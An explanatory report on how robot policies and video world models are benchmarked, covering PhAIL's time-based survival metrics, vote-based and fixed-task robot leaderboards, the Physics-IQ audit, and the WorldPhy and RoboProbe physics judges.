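A robot's success rate is the same whether it places a cup in five seconds or two minutes. In March 2026, Positronic Robotics launched PhAIL (Physical AI Leaderboard), a benchmark that takes time into account. Arkhangelskiy, who works at the company, later set out a fuller statistical method for the benchmark.

The station is a single Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, a camera above its shoulder and another on its wrist. The arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another, several items per run. People also operated the same arm remotely in 396 runs, for comparison.

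The basic measurement is T, the time needed to place one item. The clock starts at the beginning of the run, and restarts after each successful placement. From many such times the method builds a curve,

$$F(t)=P(T\le t)$$

which gives the share of items placed within t seconds. A fast policy has a curve that rises early, and a reliable policy has a curve that ends up close to 1.

The method sets an item's time to infinity if the item falls out of reach, since it will never arrive in the bin, or if the operator has to hit the safety stop. Because of these hard failures, the curve never reaches 1, and the gap between its final value and 1 is the hard-failure rate.

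A run that ends because time is up needs different treatment. All anyone knows is that the current item would have taken longer than the time already spent on it. The method uses the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a trial ends:

$$1-\hat F(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

At each recorded placement time $t_i$, $d_i$ is the number of items placed at exactly that time, and $n_i$ is the number of items neither placed nor cut off yet. An unfinished item counts toward $n_i$ until the run stops, then drops out of the calculation.

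This assumes that items cut off by the time limit would have succeeded about as often as other items that had taken equally long. The assumption favors a policy that is stuck in a loop and would have failed even with more time. It matters here because 64% to 89% of runs, depending on the policy, ran out of time.

To get a single score, the method takes the average time per item with a cap, which statisticians call the *restricted mean survival time* (RMST). It equals the area above the curve up to the cap τ:

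$$\text{RMST}(\tau)=\int_0^{\tau}\bigl(1-F(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

The cap is 240 seconds, so a lost item counts as four minutes. *Human-Relative Throughput* (HRT) then divides the human operator's figure by the policy's for each object, and averages the results over the four objects:

$$\text{HRT}(m,o)=\frac{\text{RMST}_{\text{human},o}(\tau)}{\text{RMST}_{m,o}(\tau)}$$

A policy that scores 50% takes twice as long per item as a person operating the same arm, with each lost item counted as taking the maximum time allowed. Comparing the policy with a person on the same object partly corrects for differences in difficulty, because awkward objects such as scissors slow the person down too.

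### Why two honest measures can disagree

Suppose policy A places the cup in 20 seconds in 80% of attempts and knocks it off the table in the others. Policy B always succeeds and always takes 60 seconds. A person operating the arm always takes 10 seconds.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success within 30 seconds | 80% | 0% |
| Success within 120 seconds | 80% | 100% |
| Average time, capped at 240 seconds | 64 seconds | 60 seconds |
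| Human-Relative Throughput | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Share of races won against the other policy | 80% | 20% |

Every row is a correct calculation from the same attempts. A leads on two of the measures and B on three, because their curves cross at 60 seconds. If breaking a cup is worse than a minute's delay, the owner should buy B. In a warehouse where someone can put a dropped towel back in the bin, A may be better.

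Epoch AI argues that speed is not the main obstacle to deployment, because a robot that works 20 hours a day can make up for being slow and a household robot can work while its owner is out. If so, reliability deserves more weight than HRT gives it with a 240-second cap. A longer cap would increase the penalty for each lost item.

Deciding whether two policies differ at all is a separate job, and PhAIL uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for it. For each object o, the test finds the largest vertical distance between the two policies' curves, a and b. It then averages that distance over the J objects:

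$$D_o=\sup_t\left|F_o^{(a)}(t)-F_o^{(b)}(t)\right|,\qquad \bar D=\frac{1}{J}\sum_o D_o$$

For policies A and B, the largest distance is 0.8, which occurs between 20 and 60 seconds. To test whether chance could produce a distance this large, the software pools the runs of both policies, repeatedly draws two random groups from the pool, and measures the distance between them. It draws whole runs rather than individual items because items in the same run share a starting layout and their times are correlated.

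The test can detect a difference at any point along two curves, even if they meet at 30 seconds. It cannot show which policy is better, and Arkhangelskiy constructs an example in which ranking policies with it would put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Ranking policies requires a score such as HRT.

### PhAIL's results in May 2026

Arkhangelskiy applied the method to about 990 runs, including the human ones. The four policies tested were π0.5, GR00T N1.6, ACT (an older design from 2023) and SmolVLA (a small model from Hugging Face). Each was fine-tuned on the same 449 demonstrations, or about 13 hours of robot operation. A scheduler chose the next policy at random, and the operator did not know which one was running.

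| Policy | Average time per item, capped | HRT | Placed within 30 seconds | Chance of beating the human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.7 s | **13.8%** | 47% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | **77.2 s** | 13.3% | **51%** | 9.5% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 44% | **13.4%** |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | – | 2.7% |
| Human operator | 10.5 s | 100% | – | – |

(Bold marks the best policy in each column.)

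The best policies took about seven times as long per item as a person operating the same arm. Arkhangelskiy also mentions a human pace of about 2.7 seconds per item, presumably for somebody working by hand, and the best policies took nearly thirty times as long as that.

Three policies each rank first in at least one column. The order of π0.5 and GR00T reverses between average time and HRT. Both metrics are computed from the same quantity, but HRT gives each object equal weight. The two policies are best treated as tied, because their 95% intervals for HRT (12.2% to 15.7% and 12.0% to 15.2%) overlap almost completely and neither of the two significance tests Arkhangelskiy ran on this pair found a significant difference.

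The tests did distinguish ACT from both leaders, and its curve crosses theirs, as in the example of the two cup policies. ACT places some items very quickly and so wins more races against the human, but it loses time later. It also dropped 5.7% of items outside the bins, the most of any policy.

*How do you know if you're making progress?*, Positronic's plain-language account of the study, says that comparing whole curves takes about a thirtieth as many attempts to find a difference as comparing success rates. This greatly overstates the advantage, because it compares the attempts needed to detect a five-point gap in success rate with those needed to detect the gaps between these policies' curves, which averaged 12 to 18 points at their widest. Smaller gaps need more attempts under any test. The formula above suggests that the estimate for success rates also counts both policies' rollouts.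 If so, the multiplier falls by about another half.

A direct comparison of the two tests on the same data is more convincing. Arkhangelskiy repeatedly drew smaller samples from the results and counted how often each test found a difference between policies. With 30 runs per policy and object, the curve test detected a difference in 90% of samples on average across the six pairs of policies, compared with 66% for success within 60 seconds. The whole advantage came from the three closest pairs. The curve test reached an 80% detection rate at 25 runs for GR00T against ACT and at 30 for π0.5 against ACT, while success rates stayed well below 80% detection for both pairs. For π0.5 against GR00T, Arkhangelskiy predicts that about 45 runs per object would be enough, if the difference in the data is real.

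The one gap in the blinding was that a reviewer who could recognise the policies by their movements used video to set the times of individual placements in about 42% of the runs. The reviewer could have shifted those times slightly but could not have added successes, because the number of successes came from the blinded operator's record.

The results cover one arm, one kind of movement and four objects that all appeared in training. Each policy was also trained with its default recipe, and a company that tuned the recipe for its own model could change the ranking. For forecasting, the sevenfold gap is much safer to use than the ranking.

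### Beating the human operator

PhAIL's headline measures have changed twice since its launch. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported on 31 March that the benchmark measured units per hour and mean time between failures. In May the headline measure was HRT. By November 2026 the leaderboard showed successful tasks per minute and reliability, and one model was ahead of the human operator on tasks per minute but behind on reliability.

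This figure may reflect a large gain in speed within six months, but it should not be compared directly with the May results to claim a sevenfold increase, because "successful tasks per minute" can mean at least two things. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on how robots can learn from their own practice, reports both. The first is the average robot time per completed task, which excludes failed runs. The second, throughput, is the number of completed tasks divided by all the time the robot spent, including time on failures.

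The time spent on failed attempts can change which policy completes more cups per minute. Policy A takes 20 seconds per attempt and fails on one cup in five. It completes three cups a minute if failures are left out, and 2.4 if each failed attempt also takes 20 seconds. If each failed attempt instead lasts four minutes, because the robot keeps trying until the time limit ends the run, Policy A completes 0.75 cups a minute, while the slower but reliable Policy B completes one.

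*Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) uses another version, which subtracts a penalty for each failure:

$$\text{score}=\frac{60}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{successes}}\frac{1}{t_i}\;-\;\frac{N_{\text{fail}}}{t_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $N_{\text{fail}}$ the number that failed, $t_i$ the time in seconds that each successful attempt took and $t_{\max}$ the time limit. With a limit of 240 seconds, Policy A scores 2.35 and Policy B scores 1. The penalty for a failure shrinks as the time limit grows, so it is very small in a test with a generous limit. With HRT, by contrast, a longer cap increases the penalty for each failure.

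A robot can complete more tasks per minute than a person and still be a poor replacement. Suppose a human operator places six items a minute without dropping any. A policy that attempts a placement every eight seconds and drops one item in ten averages 6.75 placements a minute, but it also drops 45 items an hour. If someone has to stop the line to collect them, the robot loses its lead. In the May study, the human reference was a person working through the robot's own gripper, who is also easier to beat than a packer using two hands.

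A claim that "robots now outperform humans" on such a benchmark should therefore be reported with the reliability figure and the rule for penalizing failed attempts. A fair comparison between the two dates would require running the May and November policies on the same station, with the same objects and time limit. A forecaster using the trend should include the column's formula in the question, as well as its name.

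OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that can direct a robot arm without a specialised policy, completed few tasks per minute on the November leaderboard. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that it has to pause for seconds at a time to compute its next movement, which would explain a low rate even if most of its attempts succeeded. The same model can come first on a benchmark that counts only successes.

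### Leaderboards built on votes and on fixed tasks

RoboArena avoids choosing a formula for success by asking people which of two policies did better. Volunteers at different laboratories, using the same kind of Franka arm, run a pair of policies on a task of their own choice and record which they preferred. Software turns many such votes into a ranking. Chess ratings work in a similar way. In the Elo system, a policy with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

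$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. Because volunteers bring their own objects and tables, RoboArena covers more variety than a single station can, and a developer cannot easily train for it. But a rating is only relative. If one arm freezes and the other reaches for the cup and misses, a volunteer may reasonably prefer the one that reached, and its rating goes up although neither moved the cup.

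Votes can also be manipulated. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay by a roboticist who once ran a robot competition at Meta, describes how teams gamed RoboArena for a time by volunteering to assess policies but often not completing all their assigned evaluations.

Missing evaluations can distort a ranking even if every submitted vote is honest. Suppose two policies are equally good, and an evaluator abandons half of the comparisons that the favoured one is losing. That policy then wins two-thirds of the recorded comparisons, a lead of about 120 Elo points. Hiding the policies' names only partly prevents this, because a team may recognise its own policy by how it moves, as PhAIL's video reviewer could. RoboArena has since added a label for policies with few evaluations, but a policy with many evaluations can still benefit from the missing ones.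 Counting an abandoned comparison as a loss for the evaluator's own policy would remove the incentive to abandon it.

RoboChallenge instead gives every policy the same standard tasks on real robots and ranks them by how well they succeed. This makes scores easier to interpret, because 60% means the robot did the task in 60% of attempts. The standard tasks also give developers a fixed target to train for. According to Arkhangelskiy, neither leaderboard gives confidence intervals for its ranking or tests whether neighbouring policies really differ, so a one-place lead on either is weak evidence that one policy is better.

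RoboLab-120, NVIDIA's benchmark of simulated tasks, is harder to game because NVIDIA's staff run all the evaluations and nobody else can submit results. But NVIDIA also chooses which models to test, and it competes with its own. Its Cosmos3-Nano-Policy ranked first when the essay on leaderboards was published.

GPT-6 Astra later did much better, with a success rate of 74.8% and no fine-tuning on robot data, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The article compares this with 51.0% for the best specialised model on the public leaderboard, which was not tested in the same round. In NVIDIA's own runs, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy reached 36.8% and π0.5 reached 28.0%. A gap this large is unlikely to be sampling luck, and it is good evidence that a general model can work out what to do with objects in a simulator.

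It is much weaker evidence about a working robot. In the version that scored 74.8%, Astra ran as an agent in a continuous coding session and used 30.9 million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and about $36.40 for each successful task. A simpler version, which issued commands directly, succeeded 66.3% of the time at about $1.96 per success, but each decision took 18.56 seconds on average. A simulator can wait that long for the next command, but on a real conveyor the cup would have moved on. By comparison, the person operating PhAIL's arm needs only 10.5 seconds to place a whole item, and the specialised policies respond within milliseconds.

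### Why the leaderboards name different winners

| Leaderboard | Where the robots run | Who tests | Among the leading entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboArena | Real Franka arms | Volunteers | Spirit, on few evaluations; DreamZero, a world action model |
| RoboLab-120 | Simulation | NVIDIA's staff | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, then GPT-6 Astra |
| RoboDojo | Simulation, with a separate set of real tasks | An academic consortium | GPT-6 Astra, briefly, in simulation |

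The RoboArena and RoboLab rankings differ partly because they include different policies. Spirit, a Chinese start-up's policy, was competing for first place on RoboArena but was absent from RoboLab, so RoboLab's ranking does not show how other policies compare with it.

The mix of tasks matters at least as much. RoboDojo's simulated benchmark has 42 tasks. Some need precise movement, such as inserting tubes into a rack, and others mostly need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra was excellent at the knowledge tasks and did poorly on the precise ones, while the best specialised policies did the reverse. Understanding Robots concluded that a couple more tasks of the kind Astra is bad at could have put another model first. RoboDojo now lists systems like Astra separately from specialised policies.

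Rankings also vary within a single leaderboard, depending on which tasks are counted. When the essay on leaderboards appeared, π0.5 was second overall on RoboLab, but DreamZero was second on the complex tasks alone. The results differ again on MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI that includes mobile robots. Its entries include TiPToP, which combines pretrained models with a conventional motion planner.

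The leaderboards still have some use, because a policy that does well on several of them, with different judges and tasks, probably deserves some of its reputation. π0.5 has stayed near the top of established leaderboards for longer than language models usually do, which the essay attributes to tens of thousands of hours of high-quality robot data. But an average over 42 tasks predicts performance on a particular job only if the job resembles those tasks. A laboratory that needs tubes put in a rack can learn more from a policy's score on that task than from its overall rank.

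The public rankings also omit many of the strongest candidates. Understanding Robots found almost no independent evaluation of the top American robot models. Generalist's GEN-1.5, Dyna's DYNA-2 and Skild's S1 have appeared in impressive videos and company posts, while the American entries on leaderboards such as RoboDojo come mostly from organisations that release their models openly. The best public score is therefore a lower bound on what robots can already do on that benchmark, and it may jump simply because a company submits a model it already had. Forecasters have to estimate who will enter as well as how fast the technology is improving.

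## Testing whether generated video obeys physics

A robot trial usually ends with a physical result that people can check, such as a cup standing on a saucer. A video world model produces only a clip, so somebody has to judge whether the things in it moved as real things would. A clip can look realistic without obeying physics. In an early test, the video generator Runway Gen 3 had to continue a scene in which a burning match goes into a glass of water. Every frame looked convincing, but when the flame touched the water, a candle appeared and the match lit it.

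Testers can compare a clip with film of the same event, ask people or a trained model to look for impossible events, or measure the motion with software. These approaches sometimes rank the same models in opposite orders. (Models that predict in latent space produce no clip at all, so they need the surprise tests described in the next section.)

### Comparing a clip with a real experiment

The match scene comes from Physics-IQ, a benchmark that Motamed, Culp and colleagues introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They filmed 66 small experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of dominoes, so only part of the row should fall. They filmed each experiment twice from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame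 of that clip, usually with a written description, and generates the remaining five seconds. In the domino experiment, the generated part starts after the first domino has tipped but before it touches the second.

The cameras never move, so software can find movement by looking for pixels that change between frames. It marks the moving region in the real film, A, and in the generated clip, B, and calculates their overlap, known as intersection over union:

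$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Physics-IQ uses three versions of this overlap. The spatial version covers everywhere something moved during the clip. The spatiotemporal version compares the regions frame by frame, so it also tests timing. The weighted version accounts for how much movement occurred in each place. A separate measurement, the mean squared error (MSE) between pixels, detects faults such as an object changing colour.

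Real events vary, so even a perfect model could not match the film exactly. The moving regions in two takes of the same experiment had an average spatial overlap of only 0.68. The score therefore divides the model's average overlap, $\bar v$, by the average overlap between the two real takes, $\bar r$:

$$s=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{M}\frac{\bar v_M}{\bar r_M}-\left(\bar v_{\text{MSE}}-\bar r_{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

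The sum covers the three overlaps. A score of 100% means that a generated clip resembles the film as closely as a second take of the same scene would.

In January 2025 the best of eight models, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5%. OpenAI's first Sora came last with 10.0%, although the language model used to judge realism was worst at distinguishing Sora's clips from real film. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and the physics score, but with eight models only a very strong correlation would have been significant. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which is more a failure to follow the prompt than a failure of physics.

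The published version of the study also checks the scores against human opinion. Motamed and colleagues showed people pairs of clips from different models in 25 scenarios and asked which was more plausible. In three of the four match-ups, people preferred the higher-scoring model, by 22 to 3, 19 to 6 and 16 to 9. In the fourth, between two models only about a point apart, they preferred the lower-scoring one by 15 to 10. Large gaps in score therefore seem to match people's judgments of plausibility, though small gaps may not.

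### What the audit changed

By mid-2026 the best score on Physics-IQ had reached 62.6%, and developers were using the benchmark to guide their work. In June, *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark, with two of the original benchmark's senior authors as advisers. The audit found at least one fault in more than half of the 198 videos used for scoring.

In 69 cases, the text prompt was wrong or unclear. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate the ball's speed, so a clip in which the ball stopped short was a reasonable answer. In 59 cases, something irrelevant moved in the real video. Often this was the mechanical grabber that had just released a falling object, so a model's score depended partly on how well it predicted the grabber's movements.

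The auditors rewrote the prompts, following each developer's guidelines, and added a sentence saying that the scene contains only the objects and actions described. When asked for a duck standing still on a table, the open model Wan 2.2 had generated a hand reaching for it. The new tennis ball prompt says that the ball hits the duck, which removes the ambiguity about speed but gives away part of the answer. The auditors also froze the parts of the real film that contained irrelevant movement.

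They also replaced the formula. The new one scores each clip n separately, limits every ratio to 1, and averages the results:

$$s_n=\frac{1}{4}\left[\min\left(1,\frac{r_n^{\text{MSE}}}{v_n^{\text{MSE}}}\right)+\sum_{M}\min\left(1,\frac{v_n^{M}}{r_n^{M}}\right)\right]$$

A developer can now see which experiments a model fails, and each experiment counts equally. Pixel error used to lower most models' scores by about a point, and it now makes up a quarter of the score.

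| Model | Original test | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | **35.4** | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | **34.8** |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

(Scores out of 100, averaged over four runs. Bold marks the best model in each column.)

Four of the fifteen pairs of models switched order. The new formula alone did not change the order. Better prompts roughly doubled Sora 2's score, mainly because the model moved the camera less. Freezing the irrelevant movement lowered Wan 2.2's score more than any other model's, which suggests that part of its lead had come from matching things like grabbers.

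Wan 2.2 was also the only model that did worse with the new prompts. With the old prompts, keeping the cleaned film and the new formula, it scores 34.8, level with Grok. Its fall from first to third therefore depends partly on the choice of prompts, and it would have tied with Grok if the benchmark had let each developer choose the wording.

In the audit's results, Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original test in a single run in October 2025, shortly after its release. That was higher than any model in the table. A run on the same test in December scored 13.5. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop in April 2026 but did not explain it. A company can change a model it serves online without changing the name, so anyone tracking such a model's progress needs to know when each score was measured.

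### When several futures are possible

Both versions of Physics-IQ treat one real outcome as the right answer. Suppose a pencil balanced on its tip falls to the left in the real video but could just as easily have fallen to the right. A model that always generates a perfectly realistic fall will match the filmed direction half the time. Its spatial overlap is close to 1 in those clips and close to 0 in the others, for an average of 0.5. Another model generates a pencil that splits in two and falls both ways. Its moving region contains the real one and is twice as large, so the overlap is 0.5 every time. The two models get the same average overlap, although the second breaks physics in every clip.

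The second take helps only a little. If the pencil fell left in both takes, the ceiling is 1 and the realistic model still loses half its points. If it fell in opposite directions, the ceiling is 0 and the score can't be divided by it. Filming each experiment many times and comparing the generated clip with the most similar take would work better, but it would cost much more.

A kettlebell dropped onto a pillow has only one likely outcome, but a robot arm told to put a cup on a saucer can take many different correct paths. Tests of robot video therefore rely mostly on judges.

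### Asking a judge to find violations

Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WorldPhy*, collected 300 starting images from recordings of robots, most of them real, each with an instruction such as "Pick up the red apple, place it in the yellow bowl". A video model receives the image and the instruction and generates a clip. A judge then marks the clip pass or fail on seven points:

1. Objects and robot parts keep their number and identity.
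2. Shapes change only as their materials allow.
3. Joints and connected parts move only as their construction allows.
4. Solid things do not pass through each other.
5. Objects respond to the robot only through contact.
6. Nothing hovers, falls or changes speed without a cause.
7. The clip follows the instruction.

The last point is needed because a model could avoid most violations by generating a robot that stands still. The seven do not test whether the model responds correctly to motor commands, because the model never receives any. A later section therefore considers separately whether plausible clips make a model useful for evaluating policies.

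Four people with experience in robotics rated about 2,000 generated clips to provide training data for an automated judge. GPT-6 Astra drafted an explanation for each violation they marked, and people checked the drafts. The researchers used the resulting ratings, more than 12,000 in all, to fine-tune a language model with 9 billion parameters into the judge, WorldPhyReward. It tended to miss subtle violations, so they gave violations double weight in training. They then used it to score thirteen video models.

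| Model | Total (out of 7) | Contact | Support and motion | Clip length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 6.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 15 s |
| MiniMax H3 | 6.56 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 15 s |
| Seedance 2.0 | 6.55 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 15 s |
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 6.26 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 5 s |
| LongCat-Video | 5.93 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 6 s |
| Kairos3.1-4B | 5.83 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 5 s |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 5.47 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 10 s |
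| Cosmos 3 | 4.93 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 16 s |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B | 4.90 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 5 s |
| WoW-1-Wan-14B | 4.76 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 7 s |
| LTX-2.5 Distilled | 4.08 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 15 s |
| LTX-2.5 Dev | 3.56 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 15 s |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 1.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 10 s |

Every model has its two lowest scores, out of seven, on contact and support. This is probably because a model can keep a cup's shape and colour steady by tracking only the cup, while contact depends on exactly where the cup and the gripper are relative to each other at each moment. If the cup rises while the fingers are still a few millimetres away, nearly every pixel is right, so training that rewards accurate pixels barely penalises the mistake.

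The two scores also count many of the same events. One MiniMax H3 clip shows a gap between a white cup and the gripper's fingertips, and a quarter of a second later the cup has risen above the fingertips. WorldPhyReward failed the clip on contact, because nothing gripped the cup, and on support, because nothing held it up. The two scores are within 0.01 of each other for all thirteen models, so they look more like one weakness counted twice than two separate weaknesses.

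Scores also varied with camera position, and the six best models all scored lowest on clips from a wrist camera. This is a problem for robotics because the wrist camera often gives a policy its best view of what the fingers are touching.

### How far to trust the judge

WorldPhyReward matched 73.7% of 1,400 human ratings held out of its training. A judge that passed every clip on every point would have matched 56.4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best general model tested, matched 71.1%, and GPT-6 Astra matched 66.8%. WorldPhyReward was least accurate on support (65.8%) and contact (69.5%), the two points on which every video model did worst.

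WorldPhyReward's errors probably make the best video models look better than they are. It was right about joints in only 79% of the held-out ratings, which came from clips by Cosmos 3, MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.0. Yet in the main test it failed MiniMax H3 and Seedance on joints in 1% of clips or fewer. It can't have wrongly failed many clips from those two models when it failed so few, so most of its errors on them must be missed violations.

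Chu and colleagues also asked people which of two clips they preferred. WorldPhyReward agreed with them on 39 of 50 pairs from the video models in its training data and 38 of 50 pairs from other models. None of the earlier judges they tested agreed on more than 28 pairs in either set. But with only 50 pairs, the 95% interval for the second result is about 63% to 86%. The judge is good enough to separate Kling from CogVideoX, but Kling and MiniMax H3 differ by only about ten violations in 300 clips, too few for this judge to rank them.

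### Measuring contact and rigidity

A judge that looks at a whole clip can miss a violation that lasts a few frames. *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses software to find the relevant frames and measure what happens in them. Its five metrics cover contact, objects that appear or vanish, solid things that pass through each other, deformed robots and deformed objects.

The contact metric checks that an object starts to move only after the robot has touched it.

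1. Software outlines the object and follows points along its edge to find the frames in which it moves.
2. It outlines the gripper and picks up to twelve frames in which the gripper and the object come closest together.
3. A gripper in front of a cup can overlap it in the image without touching it. A small vision-language model therefore looks at close-ups around each chosen frame and estimates the probability of contact, $P_C$, and the probability that contact is unclear, $P_U$.
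4. The software keeps only those frames that object motion follows within 36 frames, and takes the best score among them:

$$S=\max_t\;100\left(P_C+\tfrac{1}{2}P_U\right)$$

5. Separately, Gemini looks at sixteen frames from the whole clip and estimates the probability, a, that something moved without plausible contact.

The final violation score combines the two results:

$$V=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\rho(a)+1-\rho(S)\right]$$

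Here ρ is a clip's percentile rank among all the clips in the test, so the same clip would get a higher V in a batch of better clips. Because of the maximum, S is high if the gripper touches the cup once and the cup moves, even if the cup later floats along behind the gripper. Only Gemini's estimate can reveal that problem.

The robot deformation metric depends more on geometry. A robot's forearm can swing and turn, but it cannot bend. Software tracks many points on the forearm in three dimensions and finds the single rotation $\hat R_t$ and shift $\hat T_t$ that best carry the whole part from a reference frame q to a later frame t. Whatever movement is left over for point i is the residual:

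$$r_i(t)=\frac{\left\|\hat R_t\,x_i(q)+\hat T_t-x_i(t)\right\|}{L}$$

where $x_i$ is the point's position and L the length of the part. If a rigid forearm swings across the table, the rotation and shift account for all of the movement and the residual is zero. If a 40-centimetre forearm warps so that a point ends up 2 centimetres from where a rigid forearm would have carried it, the residual is 0.05. Dividing by the length means that the result does not depend on the overall scale of the 3D reconstruction.

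In each frame, the metric takes the 90th percentile of the residuals, so a few badly tracked points do not decide the result. It then takes the worst frame in the clip, because warping is often brief, but this means that one frame of bad tracking can make an intact robot look deformed.

### How the measurements compare with judges

To test the metrics, Yang and colleagues built RP-Bench, which contains 761 clips that five video models generated for 239 robot tasks. Two people independently labelled each clip for the five violations. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on 86% to 95% of clips, depending on the violation. The researchers also added 130 real recordings, which they assumed to be free of violations.

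The results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen clip with a violation a higher violation score than a randomly chosen clip without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Evaluator | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| RoboProbe | 0.894 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 16 frames | 0.828 |
| RoboJudge-9B, a trained judge | 0.669 |
| RBench, physical score | 0.620 |
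| PAI-Bench, motion smoothness | 0.503 |

RBench (also R-Bench) is a robot video benchmark that asks a general vision-language model questions. PAI-Bench covers physical AI more broadly, and motion smoothness is only one of its measures. The near-chance result makes sense because a cup can move smoothly while floating through the air. A high PAI-Bench smoothness score is therefore no evidence that a clip obeys physics, and a high RBench score is weak evidence.

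Much of RoboProbe's advantage seems to come from selecting the right frames. On judging whether solid objects passed through each other, Gemini scored 0.781 with sixteen evenly spaced frames and 0.894 with frames chosen by the geometry software, using the same basic prompt.

RoboProbe's advantage over Gemini shrinks on MiraBench, a separate set of humanoid robot clips labeled by another team. RoboProbe's contact metric scored 0.763 and Gemini 0.748, in a sample with only eight contact violations. RoboProbe's lead on solidity was larger, at 0.787 against 0.736. RP-Bench defines violations the same way RoboProbe's metrics do, which may help RoboProbe on that benchmark.

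False alarms are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to certify a good model. RoboProbe flagged contact violations in 17.7% of the real recordings, compared with 23.0% of the clips from Cosmos3-Nano. At that rate, it would flag more than one in six clips from a video model that never broke the contact rule. Gemini's false alarm rate on contact was about half of RoboProbe's.

The human labels in RP-Bench also cast some doubt on the finding that contact is the main weakness. Deformed robots were the most common violation for every video model, and people saw them in 74% of the Cosmos3-Nano clips they rated for deformation. In WorldPhy, WorldPhyReward failed Cosmos 3 on shape and material in 32% of clips and on joints in 15%. The clips differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that WorldPhyReward misses many small deformations. If it caught them, contact might no longer be the weakest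 category.

### Why Cosmos 3 leads in one place and comes eighth in another

In June 2026, NVIDIA called Cosmos 3 a new state of the art and said it outperformed specialised open models in every capability NVIDIA compared. NVIDIA also reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked a version of Cosmos 3 as the best open image-to-video model. Five months later, Cosmos 3 ranked eighth of thirteen on WorldPhy, behind five other open models.

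Part of the conflict arises because the two results are for different versions of Cosmos3. Artificial Analysis ranked a post-trained model first, meaning NVIDIA had trained it further for that particular task. NVIDIA's release includes a version of the larger Cosmos3-Super for turning images into video. WorldPhy tested Cosmos3-Nano, the smaller general model with 16 billion parameters, so its result does not contradict the ranking.

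But NVIDIA also published an image-to-video score for Nano itself, and different tests still put it in different places:

| Test | Cosmos3-Nano | HunyuanVideo-1.5 | Wan 2.2 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's image-to-video score | 82.7 | – | 81.3 |
| Physics-IQ Verified | 29.1 | 33.4 | 32.2 |
| WorldPhy total | 4.93 | 5.47 | 6.26 |
| RP-Bench, violations found by people (lower is better) | 28.1% | 39.8% | – |

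Clip length could explain much of the WorldPhy result. A clip fails if a violation occurs anywhere in it, so longer clips have more chances to fail. Cosmos3-Nano generated 16 seconds for each task and Wan 2.2 generated 5. If violations occur at a steady rate, a model that passes a 5-second clip with probability p passes a 16-second clip with probability of about

$$p^{16/5}$$

Wan's contact score of 0.79 would then fall to about 0.47, below Nano's 0.58. The same correction would put LongCat, Kairos and Hunyuan below Nano, which would rank fourth on contact, behind the three leaders, which also made long clips. The steady rate is a rough assumption, because many contact errors happen at the moment of grasping and a longer clip does not always contain more grasps. The true effect of clip length is probably smaller, but readers need to know it to interpret the WorldPhy ranking safely.

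WorldPhy also ran Nano at a lower resolution than the Physics-IQ audit did, 480 by 384 pixels instead of 1280 by 720. Prompts may also have mattered, since NVIDIA's own entry on the Physics-IQ leaderboard used prompts rewritten by a separate system, while WorldPhy and the audit both gave Nano its prompts directly. But in the audit, having Claude Opus 4.8 expand the improved prompts added only about one point, which would not have lifted Nano past Wan or Hunyuan.

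The judge may also be biased by its training data. WorldPhyReward was trained on clips by Cosmos3-Nano, MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.0, made from the same 300 tasks, so it may detect Nano's typical mistakes more readily than those of Hunyuan, whose clips were not in the training data. MiniMax H3 and Seedance still finished near the top, so being in the training data does not guarantee a low score. The preference tests cannot show whether this bias exists, because each comparison was between two models from the training data or two models outside it.

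RP-Bench avoids this problem by using human labels, and Nano had the lowest violation rate of the five models it tested. But Nano's rate covers all 239 tasks and Hunyuan's covers only 130, so Nano may have had an easier mix. Hunyuan deformed the robot in 56% of its clips, compared with 74% of Nano's, but did worse on the other four types of violation. An average that gave more weight to deformation could therefore put Hunyuan ahead.

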